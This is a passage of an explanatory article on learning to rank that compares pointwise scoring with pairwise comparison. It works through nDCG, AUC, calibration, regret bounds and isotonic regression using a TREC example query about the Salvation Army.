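# Scoring versus comparing: pointwise and pairwise relevance estimation in learning to rank

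## What does it mean to score, compare and rank documents?

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning concerned with putting items in order, most often documents by how well they answer a search query. Web search is the standard case, but recommending films and choosing which passages a language model should read before it answers a question are problems of the same kind. In the pointwise approach, a ranking system scores each document by itself and sorts by the scores. In the pairwise approach, it looks at two documents together and decides which is better. Scoring demands more than comparing, because correct scores can be sorted into a ranking, but the scores cannot be recovered from the ranking alone.

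*Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023) describes the ranking problem as ordering a set of documents for a given query so that the list maximises some measure of user satisfaction. No search engine can run a slow model on every document in its index, so a fast method first retrieves a pool of candidates and a slower, more accurate model then reorders them, a step called reranking. *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking* (Cossock and Zhang) describes a web-search setting in which the pool might hold 100,000 pages. Research benchmarks use far smaller pools. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation organised by the US standards institute NIST, gave all participants in its 2021 reranking task the same 100 documents to reorder. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025), this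 let them concentrate on estimating relevance without building a whole search engine.

### One query and four passages

The query "when was the salvation army founded" comes from TREC's 2019 test set. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) prints two passages for it with the grades that NIST's assessors gave. A and D below are those passages, and B and C are invented to fill in the middle of the scale.

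| Passage | Content | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | William Booth founded the Salvation Army in London's East End in 1865 | 3 |
| B | A long life of Booth that mentions the 1865 founding in passing | 2 |
| C | An account of the Salvation Army's beliefs, with no dates | 1 |
| D | The army's military-style command structure of 1878, the year its name came into use | 0 |

The grades record relevance, or how well a document answers the query. On the scale in the *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), a passage gets a 3 if it is all about the query and has the exact answer, a 2 if its answer is unclear or buried in other material, a 1 if it seems related but has no answer, and a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. Web search companies often use five grades, from 0 to 4. Relevance can also be expressed as the probability that a person would judge the document relevant.

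A reader may well disagree with the 0 for passage D, which is at least about the Salvation Army. Agichtein and colleagues had a language model write three small grading programs for this query, which gave D scores of 1, 0 and 1. Such disagreement is normal. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) treats every relevance judgement as one person's opinion and cites 60% as a common figure for the overlap between two assessors.

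A scoring function takes the query and a document and returns a number. The ranker then sorts the documents by that number. If the function returns 2.6 for A, 1.1 for B, 1.4 for C and 0.3 for D, the resulting order is A, C, B, D, with B and C the wrong way round.

### Three ways to pose the problem

In the pointwise formulation, each training example consists of the query, one passage and that passage's grade, such as (query, A, 3), so the four passages supply four examples. The model learns to predict the grade, for instance by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the grade. This is ordinary regression, or classification if the model picks a grade from a fixed set. The judgement is cardinal because the model outputs a number for each passage.

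A pairwise training example consists of a query, two passages and a label for the better passage, such as (query, B, C, "B is better"). Two passages with equal grades don't form an example, so four passages with four different grades give six. For each pair, the model outputs an ordinal judgement, which gives the order of the two passages but no number. Counting each passage's wins can turn the six judgements into a ranking. If a model gets every pair right except B against C, then A wins three times, C twice, B once and D never, and the order is again A, C, B, D.

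Counting wins may not produce a clear ranking. Cossock and Zhang point out that a rule for comparing pairs can contradict itself, preferring B to C, C to D and D to B. Preferences are transitive when A beating B and B beating C always means that A beats C. A scoring function is always transitive because it orders documents by number. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the size of the pool, reaching 4,950 for 100 documents.

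In the listwise formulation, a single training example contains the query, all four passages, and either their grades or, equivalently, their correct order A, B, C, D. The output is one of the 24 possible orders of the passages, which a language model can produce directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) numbers the passages in its prompt and has the model reply with only a chain of those numbers, in descending order of relevance.

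### Measuring an ordering

The usual measure of ranking quality for graded documents is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each document contributes a gain that depends on its grade, and a discount shrinks the gain the further down the list the document stands. In the version that Bruch and colleagues give, with *k* the number of positions that count,

DCG@*k* = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1), summed over positions 1 to *k*.

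Grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore have gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. nDCG is a ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers print it as 0 to 100. Here the best order is A, B, C, D, with a DCG of 7 + 1.893 + 0.5 + 0 = 9.393. The table shows the calculation for the order A, C, B, D and for the worst order, D, C, B, A.

| Position | Discount factor | Good order | Bad order |
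|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | A: 7.000 | D: 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | C: 0.631 | C: 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.500 | B: 1.500 | B: 1.500 |
| 4 | 0.431 | D: 0.000 | A: 3.015 |
| DCG | | 9.131 | 5.146 |
| nDCG | | 0.972 | 0.548 |

Swapping B and C in the middle of the list lowers nDCG by less than 0.03, while moving the best passage from top to bottom lowers it by more than 0.4. Even the worst order scores 0.548, because with only four passages the best one still adds to the score from last place. An nDCG above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a short list is ranked well. The score also depends on how gain is defined. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses the grade itself as the gain when computing ordinary nDCG, and with that gain the worst order would score 0.614.

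AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random relevant document is ranked above a random irrelevant one, with ties counting half. Each document must count as either relevant or irrelevant. The 2022 TREC track counts passages with grades 2 and 3 as relevant, so A and B are relevant, C and D are not, and there are four pairs to check. The good order gets every pair right except B and C, so its AUC is 3/4. The bad order gets all four wrong, so its AUC is 0. If grade 1 also counted as relevant, as it did for whole documents in the 2021 track, the good order would have an AUC of 1.

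AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, and it gives no extra weight to the top of the list. The orders C, A, B, D and A, C, D, B both have an AUC of 0.5, but their nDCG values are 0.74 and 0.95. Cossock and Zhang make the same criticism of pairwise error in general, because search engine users see the first few results and a mistake there does more harm than one at the bottom.

Both nDCG and AUC depend only on the order of the scores. The scoring function above gave A, B, C and D scores of 2.6, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.3. Multiplying these by a thousand, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them, changes neither measure. A second scoring function might return 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. It predicts the grades much less accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.175 against 0.305 for the first function, but it ranks the documents perfectly, so both nDCG and AUC equal 1.

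Sorting by score does not determine the order of tied documents. Rounding the first function's scores to whole grades, for example, gives B and C the same score of 1. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, the standard TREC evaluation program sorts tied documents in reverse alphabetical order of their identifiers. The survey reports that ties can alter published results in the third decimal place. This effect is small, but coarse grades produce many ties.

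### Calibration and regret

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the documents with a score of 0.7 are relevant. If only 40% are relevant, those scores are too high, but the scorer may still rank the documents correctly.

Calibration can improve without changing the ranking, as Schmidt and colleagues show. They first had a language model judge documents against one another within each query, which gave scores with no common scale across queries. They then shifted and stretched each query's scores, using the same model's yes-or-no answers to five fixed questions about each document. This made scores more comparable across queries, and the average gap between the predicted and the actual rate of "yes" fell from 0.371 to 0.017. The order within each query stayed the same, so nDCG against a fixed set of grades could not have changed.

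Regret is the error of a model minus the smallest error any model could have on the same problem. Suppose that 70 of 100 assessors prefer B to C and the other 30 prefer C. A model that always picks B disagrees with 30% of the assessors, but no model could do better, so its regret is zero. A model that always picks C disagrees with 70% and has a regret of 0.4. For DCG, regret is the best achievable value minus the value achieved. If the four grades are certain, the order A, C, B, D has a regret of 9.393 − 9.131 = 0.262. Cossock and Zhang prove that when grades are uncertain, sorting documents by their expected gain gives the highest expected DCG. The regret bounds that connect errors in scores to errors in rankings use this order as their benchmark.

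### The judge's question and the learner's loss

Pointwise and pairwise each have two meanings in this literature. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* defines them by the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A pointwise loss adds up errors on single documents, and a pairwise loss adds up errors on pairs. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) defines them by what the trained ranker does, so a pointwise ranker scores each document independently. Whether a ranker judges single documents or pairs can vary separately from the loss used to train it.

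Most older systems mix scoring and comparing. Assessors grade documents one at a time, and a program turns the grades into pairs (A has a 3 and C a 1, so A is better). A scoring function then learns from the pairs through a surrogate loss, a stand-in for the ranking error that is easy to minimise. The trained function still scores each document alone. Ai, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* that this was true of virtually all algorithms at the time, whether their loss was pointwise, pairwise or listwise.

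A model can also be trained on pairwise judgements and still be pointwise. In *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a large language model judge which of two passages was more relevant, then trained a much smaller model on the answers with a pairwise loss. The small model takes one passage as input and outputs one number. Its best version averaged an nDCG of 76.9 over the first ten positions, against 76.2 for the large model making comparisons. The difference means little because the test set had only about 45 queries and each training run was done only once, but the results suggest that a scoring function can learn most of the information in pairwise comparisons. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) applies the same method to the educational quality of web texts.

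A direct test of whether a finished model should score or compare would train both kinds of model on the same labels. *InfluMatch* (2026), on finding social media influencers for advertisers, does this. One model learns to read two candidates and name the better one, and another learns from the same pairs to score a single candidate. However, the two models also differ in their training objective. When a paper reports that pairwise beats pointwise, it therefore helps to check whether the difference came from the question the judge was asked, the training loss or the form of the finished ranker.

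### Two claims

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, give two reasons for having language models compare passages. Ranking needs only relative order, so calibrated scores are unnecessary, and comparing two passages is much simpler for a language model than estimating a calibrated relevance score for one.

The first reason follows logically from what a ranking is, so it holds for any judge. The second is an empirical claim about how often particular judges make mistakes, so it could hold for people but not for language models, or for one model but not its successor. This claim has support from *RankSteer* (2026), which starts from the observation that language models that score passages one at a time consistently rank them less well than those that compare them. But the paper attributes part of the gap to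 relevance information that the models hold internally and don't express in their output scores.

Neither claim implies the other. A judge might score passages consistently but favour whichever passage comes first in the prompt when comparing them. That judge would rank passages better by scoring them, even though ranking requires less than scoring.

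## Why do correct scores give a ranking, but a ranking not give the scores?

Sorting documents by their true relevance scores produces a ranking that no other can beat on average. A ranking doesn't determine the scores, because many different sets of scores produce the same order. Both results are easy to prove, but scores that are only roughly right guarantee little about the ranking, and a good ranker combined with a sample of labelled documents can yield usable scores.

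### Why sorting by the true score is best

Let η(x) be the probability that document x is relevant to the query. The ranking error is 1 − AUC, the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs in the wrong order. Take two documents with η = 0.9 and η = 0.6 and independent labels. The first is relevant and the second irrelevant with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The opposite happens with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Otherwise the two labels agree, and the order doesn't affect the AUC. Ranking the first document higher is therefore wrong 6% of the time, compared with 36% for the reverse order.

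For any two documents x and x′, the difference between these probabilities is

η(x)(1 − η(x′)) − η(x′)(1 − η(x)) = η(x) − η(x′),

so the document with the higher η should come first. Sorting by η puts every pair in its better order at once, and no ranking can have a lower expected error. Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, gives the exact cost of any other ranking:

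ranking regret = E[ |η(x) − η(x′)| × w ] / (2p(1 − p)).

Here E is the average over random pairs, p is the overall share of relevant documents, and w is 1 if the scores put the pair in the wrong order, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. Reversing two documents with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 counts six times as much as reversing two with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.6.

For graded documents and DCG, Cossock and Zhang use a swap argument. Suppose a document with an expected gain of 1 stands first and one with an expected gain of 3 stands second. The discount factors for these positions are 1 and 0.631, so swapping the documents adds (1 − 0.631) × (3 − 1) = 0.738 to the expected DCG. In general, swapping the documents at positions k and k′ changes the expected DCG by

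(c_k − c_k′) × (g_k′ − g_k),

where c is the discount factor of a position and g the expected gain of the document that stood there. This is positive whenever the better position holds the worse document. Any list that is out of order contains such a pair, so a swap can improve it. Only a list sorted by expected gain leaves nothing to improve. Cossock and Zhang call the expected gain the Bayes scoring function.

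However, the scores must correctly estimate the right quantity. Suppose document X certainly has grade 2, while document Y is equally likely to have grade 3 or grade 0. With the usual gains of 7 for grade 3 and 3 for grade 2, the best order depends on the measure.

| Quantity to sort by | X | Y | Which goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected grade | 2 | 1.5 | X |
| Expected gain (best for DCG) | 3 | 3.5 | Y |
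| Expected gain ÷ best possible DCG (best for nDCG) | 0.669 | 0.394 | X |

A ranker with correct expected grades would put X first and lose some DCG. Putting X first is better for nDCG, however, because nDCG divides by the best possible DCG, which is high (8.893 instead of 3) whenever Y's gain is high. With yes-or-no relevance and a gain of 1 for a relevant document, the expected gain is η, so the same order is best for both AUC and DCG.

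### What a ranking leaves out

A strictly increasing function can change every score without changing the order. Suppose three documents have true probabilities of relevance of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a ranker gives them scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The ranking is perfect, but a system that shows only documents scoring above 0.5 would show two documents if it used the true probabilities and none if it used the ranker's scores. A different rule for choosing the cut-off wouldn't help, because 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 might be the true probabilities for another query, and then showing none would be correct.

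Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, study what it takes to turn a ranker into a classifier or a probability estimator. Their reply to the paper's reviewers, published by NeurIPS, includes an example that shows how much error the missing information can cause. A ranker gives five equally common items the scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. This order is optimal whether the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 or 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. In the first case, the best classifier accepts only the last item and errs 22% of the time. In the second, it accepts the last four and errs 20% of the time. Someone who has only the ranking can't tell which case applies and may choose the wrong cut-off. Using the second cut-off in the first case raises the error from 22% to 46%, and the opposite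 mistake raises it from 20% to 48%.

This matters wherever a decision depends on the score itself. In online advertising, the predicted chance of a click affects the auction and the price as well as the order of the ads, as *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper also explains why models trained to rank tend to have meaningless scores. When the second document in a pair is better, a common pairwise loss is −log σ(s₂ − s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the documents' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a query leaves it unchanged, and training does not fix their overall level.

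Bai and colleagues measured the effect on Web30K, a public collection of about 31,500 web queries, treating every grade above 0 as relevant. They trained a model with a listwise loss that also stays the same when all of a query's scores shift by the same amount. The model's nDCG over the first ten positions was 0.4578. Read as probabilities, its scores had a log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, of 23.77. Using the overall share of relevant documents as the prediction for every document would give about 0.69. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities, a method called Platt scaling. The log loss fell to 0.61 and the nDCG stayed at 0.4578.

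Rankings made separately for each query lose even more information. Every list has a first place, whether the pool holds ten good answers or none, so a search engine can't infer from a document's rank whether the query has a good answer. Results from Schmidt and colleagues give an idea of how much is lost. They averaged their language model's comparison-based scores over each query's documents and checked whether queries with high averages also had high human grades. The correlation was 0.538, and it rose to 0.795 once they had put all queries on one scale. Adding a constant to each query's scores wouldn't have been enough, because the same gap in scores could mean a different gap in relevance from one query to another. On one group of benchmarks, they had to multiply each query's scores by a factor that ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, even leaving out the most extreme tenth of queries.

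### How errors in the scores carry over to the ranking

No real scorer knows η exactly. What a ranking loses when the scores are slightly wrong follows from Agarwal's formula in a few steps. Write η̂(x) for the estimate of η(x), and suppose that the estimates reverse two documents whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. For that to happen, the first estimate must be too low, or the second too high, or both, by at least 0.3 in total. In general, the two errors in a misordered pair add up to at least the true gap:

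|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ |η̂(x) − η(x)| + |η̂(x′) − η(x′)|.

Replacing the gap in the regret formula with the sum of the errors, and averaging over all pairs, gives twice the average error in the numerator. The 2 cancels, which leaves the bound that Narasimhan and Agarwal take from earlier work by Clémençon and Robbiano:

ranking regret ≤ E|η̂(x) − η(x)| / (p(1 − p)).

As the estimates approach the truth, the ranking therefore approaches the best possible one, and converting the estimates into a ranking requires no further data. Agarwal extends this result to several standard training losses, including the logistic loss. Logistic regression is trained on individual documents rather than pairs, but if the model is flexible enough to represent η, its AUC approaches the best possible AUC as its loss approaches the minimum over all possible models.

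The bound is a weak guarantee in practice. If half of all documents are relevant, an average error of 0.05 limits the ranking regret to 0.2, which is a large loss of AUC. If one document in a hundred is relevant, dividing by p(1 − p) multiplies the average error by 101. An average error of 0.01 then gives a limit of 1.01, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The second case is more realistic for search, where relevant documents are often rare. Agarwal reports a better rate when the true probabilities are well spread out and few documents are nearly tied.

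The bound also holds in only one direction, because large errors in scores do not harm a ranking if they leave the order unchanged. The ranker with outputs of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has an average error of 0.37 against true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the three documents are equally common, the bound is 1.49, but the regret is zero.

Cossock and Zhang prove a similar bound for DCG. If f(x) is the predicted gain of a document and g(x) its true expected gain, then for each query

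DCG regret ≤ √(2 Σ cᵢ²) × √(Σ (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))²).

The first sum runs over the discount factors of the positions, and the second over the documents. Least-squares regression minimizes the second factor, so the bound justifies training a ranker to predict gains. For the four Salvation Army passages, the true gains of A, B, C and D are 7, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a model predicts 6, 1.5, 2 and 0. The first factor is 1.915 and the second 2.062, so the DCG of the model's ranking can be at most 3.95 below the best possible value of 9.393. The model ranks the passages A, C, B, D, and its DCG is 0.262 below the best.

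Part of this slack arises because the bound treats an error on any document alike, while DCG depends mostly on the top of the list. Cossock and Zhang show the difference with three documents whose true values are 1, 1 and 0. The first position has a weight of 2, the second a weight of 1 and the third no weight. The loss of DCG is then at most

2 × (error on the bad document) + (error on the first good one) + (error on the second good one).

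No smaller multipliers would work. For example, if the model gives all three documents a score of 1, the bad document can end up on top, and this error of 1 on a single document then lowers the DCG by 2, from 3 to 1.

They conclude from a more general version of this result that a model needs accurate estimates for the best documents, but for the rest it only needs to avoid overestimates large enough to push them near the top. It makes no difference whether an irrelevant page scores 0.1 or −5. They therefore propose a regression that gives more weight to the important documents and penalises overestimates of the others. A variant helped to optimise Yahoo's search engine at the time. So even a pointwise method does not need fully correct scores if its only purpose is to rank.

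### Recovering the scores with some labelled documents

A ranking alone doesn't give the scores. According to *Bipartite Ranking* (Menon and Williamson, 2016), the true probabilities are already an optimal ranker. An optimal ranker can also be turned into a correct probability estimator, but the transformation depends on the data, so it can't be fixed in advance.

Labelled examples can supply that transformation. Suppose a large collection contains many documents of each of the three kinds above, and the ranker gives them 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Someone who checks a sample of the documents scored 0.30 will find that about 90% are relevant, and can replace 0.30 with 0.9. Doing the same for the other two scores recovers all the true values. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) proves in general that a ranker with the best possible AUC and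 calibrated scores must output η itself. In the proof, an optimal ranker's scores are a strictly increasing function of η, so all documents with the same score have the same η. Calibration then requires the score to equal the share of those documents that are relevant, which is η.

Real scores rarely repeat, so there is usually only one labelled document at each score. Isotonic regression handles this by finding the non-decreasing function of the score that has the smallest squared error on the labels. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this function by going through the documents from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If the new average is lower than that of the preceding block, it merges those two blocks as well.

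In the following example, a ranker has given six documents scores from 12 to 50, and an assessor has labelled each one relevant (1) or irrelevant (0).

| Ranker's score | 12 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 34 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average 15 and 21 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average 34 and 50 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Merge 30 into that block | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

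The last merge is necessary because the document with a score of 30 had a value of 1, which is higher than the 1/2 that follows it. After this merge, the values never fall as the score rises. They are also calibrated on these six documents, since each block's value is the share of its documents that are relevant. For a new document, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the usual rule of drawing straight lines between the fitted points and using the end values beyond them. A score of 25 would give 0.57, and a score of 60 would give 2/3.

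In the example, every new document with a score below 12 gets a probability of 0 because of one irrelevant document. Menon and colleagues describe the same problem for high scores. If the highest-scoring document in the sample is relevant and no other document shares its score, every new document that scores at least as high gets a probability of 1. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) warns that isotonic regression is more prone to overfit small samples than methods that assume a particular shape for the curve. Pooling also creates ties, which Menon and colleagues suggest breaking with the original scores.

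Isotonic regression can't correct a bad order. The document with a score of 50 was irrelevant, but the method could only lower its value to that of its neighbours, not move it below them. The quality of the recovered probabilities therefore depends on the quality of the ranking, and Narasimhan and Agarwal prove how. If the ranker's owner could find the best increasing transformation for the whole population, then under mild technical conditions

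squared-error regret ≤ √(8p(1 − p) × ranking regret).

Squared-error regret is the average of (η̂ − η)². With n labelled documents, isotonic regression satisfies the same bound with probability at least 1 − δ if two terms, 96√(2 ln n / n) and 2√(2 ln(8/δ) / n), are added to the right-hand side. Both terms shrink to zero as n grows. In the long run, a method that learns the best possible ranking can therefore also learn the true probabilities, if its user sets aside some of the data for calibration.

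Numerically, this guarantee is no stronger than the one for the easy direction. With half the documents relevant and a ranking regret of only 0.01, the first term is 0.14, while answering 0.5 for every document already guarantees a squared-error regret of at most 0.25. Squared-error regret can never exceed 1, but the second term alone stays above 1 until the sample has roughly 230,000 documents, so the bound is uninformative for smaller samples. The theorem establishes that the conversion works with a large enough sample, but not that a small one is enough.

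The evidence for small samples comes from experiments. Narasimhan and Agarwal divided each of several public datasets into three parts. They trained a ranker on the first part, then discarded that data. They used growing portions of the second part either to calibrate the ranker or to train a logistic regression from scratch, and tested both on the third. They report results for two datasets, Spambase, with 4,601 emails, and Internet Ads, with 3,279 items and 1,554 features. The rankers had AUCs of 0.968 and 0.982, respectively. With few new labels, calibrating the old ranker gave more accurate probabilities than training a new model, plausibly because calibration fits only one rising curve, while a new model for the ads must fit weights for 1,554 features. With plenty of new labels, they recommend training a new model, because the old ranker's mistakes limit how accurate the calibrated probabilities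 can be.

The comparison shows the value of a ranker someone already has. It doesn't show that ranking first and calibrating later needs fewer labels overall, since the ranker was trained on a third of the dataset. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that, given enough new labels, one could ignore the ranking and learn the probabilities directly, so a conversion is interesting only if it needs fewer labels than that. The authors agreed, and left open whether the labels that trained the ranker could also be used to calibrate it.

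A single curve for all documents also assumes that a given score means the same thing for every query. Scores from comparisons within each query don't satisfy this assumption, so they need a separate adjustment for each query.

The scores and the ranking can come from different sources. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), people supply a consensus ranking and a model supplies scores. Isotonic regression then changes the scores as little as possible, in squared error, so that they follow the human ranking. The scale still comes entirely from the model, so if its scores are all far too high, they will stay too high.

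### Training for both at once

Since the true probabilities are also the best scores for ranking, a single model could in principle do both jobs. The simplest way to train one is to add a regression loss to a ranking loss, but Bai and colleagues found that two common losses pull the scores towards different values. The logistic regression loss is smallest when a document's score is log(η/(1 − η)). Their listwise ranking loss is smallest when the score is log η plus any constant. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the two losses call for these scores:

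| True probability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression target | 2.20 | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| Ranking target (plus any constant) | −0.11 | −0.51 | −1.61 |

Both rows have the same order. But the gaps in the first row are equal, while in the second row one gap is more than twice the other, so no constant can turn one row into the other. Bai and colleagues changed the ranking loss so that, like the regression loss, it is smallest when the scores convert to the true probabilities. On Web30K, this model had an nDCG of 0.4680, compared with 0.4665 for the simple sum of losses and 0.4626 for regression alone. Its log loss was 0.603, compared with 0.624 for the sum and 0.600 for regression alone. The differences are small, but the new model ranked best, and its probabilities were almost as good as those from regression alone.

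They also tested the method on YouTube search, where the existing model predicted clicks and other parts of the system relied on those predictions. In a live trial with millions of users, the new model raised the rate of clicks from search by 0.66% relative to the old one and cut the share of abandoned searches by 0.31%. YouTube then adopted it. So the two goals had conflicted only because of the particular losses used.

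### When a document's value depends on its neighbours

The argument that correct scores give a ranking assumes that a document has one true value for a query, whatever else is on the list. Cossock and Zhang give a minimal example in which this assumption fails. Three documents, a, b and c, appear only two at a time, and only the top position counts. Document a is better when it appears with b, b is better when it appears with c, and c is better when it appears with a. To rank every pair correctly, a function that scores one document at a time would have to score a above b, b above c and c above a, which is impossible with any three numbers.

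Scores can still order each pair correctly if each score depends on the other document. Document a would get a 1 next to b and a 0 next to c. The swap argument remains valid because it concerns the expected gains within one set of documents. But no single score for a works in every set.

Independent relevance probabilities cannot produce such a cycle, since x should go above x′ exactly when η(x) > η(x′). Menon and Williamson connect this to an old result in economics by Eilenberg and Debreu. Apart from technical conditions for infinite sets, a scoring function can reproduce a set of preferences exactly when the preferences are transitive and cover every pair. When the preferences contain cycles, one can look for the scoring function that violates the fewest of them, but Cossock and Zhang note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases.

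They also give a condition under which the problem disappears and a single scoring function is enough: a randomly chosen assessor grades all the pages for a query, and each grade depends only on the assessor, the query and the page. A single function is still enough if, for some queries, all the grades for a query are shifted or stretched together. Test collections in which assessors grade one document at a time come close to meeting this condition.

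How useful a result is to a reader often depends on the other results in the list. Suppose a pool contains two copies of a passage with η = 0.9 and a different passage with η = 0.5. Someone who has read one copy gains nothing from the other, so the best two results are one copy and the different passage. Sorting by η returns both copies, and so does judging the documents in pairs, since each copy beats the different passage in a direct comparison. To find the better list, a ranker has to account for what is already on it. Pairwise judgements don't resolve the cycle of a, b and c either. Even if a judge correctly named the better document in all three pairs, no order of the three would agree with every answer.

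## Is it safer to learn a ranking from pairs than from scores?

Learning from pairs is safer in one respect, because a low error rate on pairs guarantees a good AUC. When relevant documents are rare, a ranking can be useless despite a very low error rate on single documents. However, much of this advantage comes from how the errors are counted, and given enough data, logistic regression on single documents also reaches the best AUC. Some common pairwise methods can converge to the wrong order no matter how much data they receive.

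### Training a scoring function on pairs

Take a pair in which one document is better, and let d be its score minus the score of the other document. Two losses are standard:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − d)

logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−d))

RankSVM, a support vector machine for ranking, uses the hinge loss. RankNet, a neural network for ranking web pages, uses the logistic loss, −log σ(d). Both losses are high when the pair is in the wrong order, and they stay above zero when the order is right but the gap is small. The hinge loss reaches zero at a gap of 1, while the logistic loss keeps falling toward zero but never reaches it. Both are convex functions of the scores, so they have no suboptimal local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck.

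The first scoring function for the Salvation Army passages gave B, the better passage, a score of 1.1 and C a score of 1.4, so d = −0.3. One gradient step of size 0.5 changes the two scores as follows.

| | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the step | 1.3 | 0.854 |
| Slope of the loss in B's score | −1 | −0.574 |
| New score of B | 1.6 | 1.387 |
| New score of C | 0.9 | 1.113 |
| Loss after the step | 0.3 | 0.565 |

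Both steps put the pair in the right order. The size of the logistic slope is σ(−d), the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order, so a badly misordered pair moves almost the full step and a correctly ordered pair with a wide gap hardly moves. In a real model, the step changes the weights that produce the scores. For a linear model, it adds 0.5 × 0.574 × (features of B − features of C) to the weights, which also changes the scores of all other passages.

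### One relevant document among 100

In *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification*, Balcan, Bansal and colleagues train a binary classifier on pairs of documents instead of training a scoring function. They take every relevant–irrelevant pair from a set of labelled documents and train the classifier to predict which of the two is relevant. To rank a new pool, they run the classifier on all the pairs and sort the documents by number of wins. If the classifier's regret on pairs is r, the ranking's AUC regret is at most 2r. For example, if 20% of the pairs are unavoidably wrong and the classifier gets another 5% wrong, the AUC is at most 0.10 below the best possible value. The bound holds for any distribution of documents and labels.

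Judging documents one at a time has no comparable guarantee. A pointwise regret of r can become an AUC regret of nr, where n is the number of documents. Suppose that only one of 100 documents, R, is relevant, and a classifier labels each document as relevant or irrelevant. If it misses R and gets everything else right, its error rate is only 1%. But all 100 documents have the same label, so sorting by label puts R in an arbitrary position.

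| Mistake | Error rate | AUC lost if ties are broken at random | AUC lost if ties go against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R labelled irrelevant | 1 of 100 documents | 0.5 | 1 |
| One irrelevant document labelled relevant | 1 of 100 documents | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| One irrelevant document preferred to R | 1 of 99 pairs | at most 0.010 | at most 0.020 |

The same pointwise error rate can therefore reduce the AUC to 0 or barely lower it, depending on which document the model gets wrong. Finer scores don't remove the problem. If a model gives R a score of 0 and every other document 0.01, its mean squared error is only 0.0101, but R comes last and the AUC is 0.

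For a pool with one relevant document, the factor of two for pairs can be proved by counting defeats. Suppose the classifier wrongly prefers f irrelevant documents to R, and that g irrelevant documents end up with at least as many wins as R. Since R has f defeats, each of these g documents has at most f, so together they have at most gf. Their games against one another account for g(g − 1)/2 defeats, and at least g − f of them lost to R. Therefore

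g(g − 1)/2 + g − f ≤ gf,

which simplifies to g ≤ 2f. Balcan and colleagues prove the same inequality for any number of relevant documents, by a longer argument about which win totals are possible.

A single mistake can reach this limit. Suppose an irrelevant document X loses to R but beats every other irrelevant document. Another irrelevant document, Y, loses to X but beats the remaining 97 and, by mistake, R. Then R, X and Y all have 98 wins. If the tie is broken against R, both X and Y rank above it, so one wrong judgement produces two misordered pairs. For R to rank last, the classifier would have to get at least 50 of the 99 pairs wrong.

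The factor of n is essentially the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) in the bound on errors in the scores. With one relevant document in n, p = 1/n and 1/(p(1 − p)) = n²/(n − 1), which is about 101 for n = 100. The formula for AUC in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) shows where this factor comes from. AUC is an average over relevant–irrelevant pairs only, and two documents drawn at random form such a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), or 0.0198 here. R belongs to all of these pairs, while each irrelevant document belongs to only one.

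### How much of the advantage comes from the counting

Pairwise error is the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs ranked in the wrong order, which equals 1 − AUC, while pointwise error is the share of all documents misclassified. The comparison is fairer if pointwise error gives the relevant documents as a group the same weight as the irrelevant ones.

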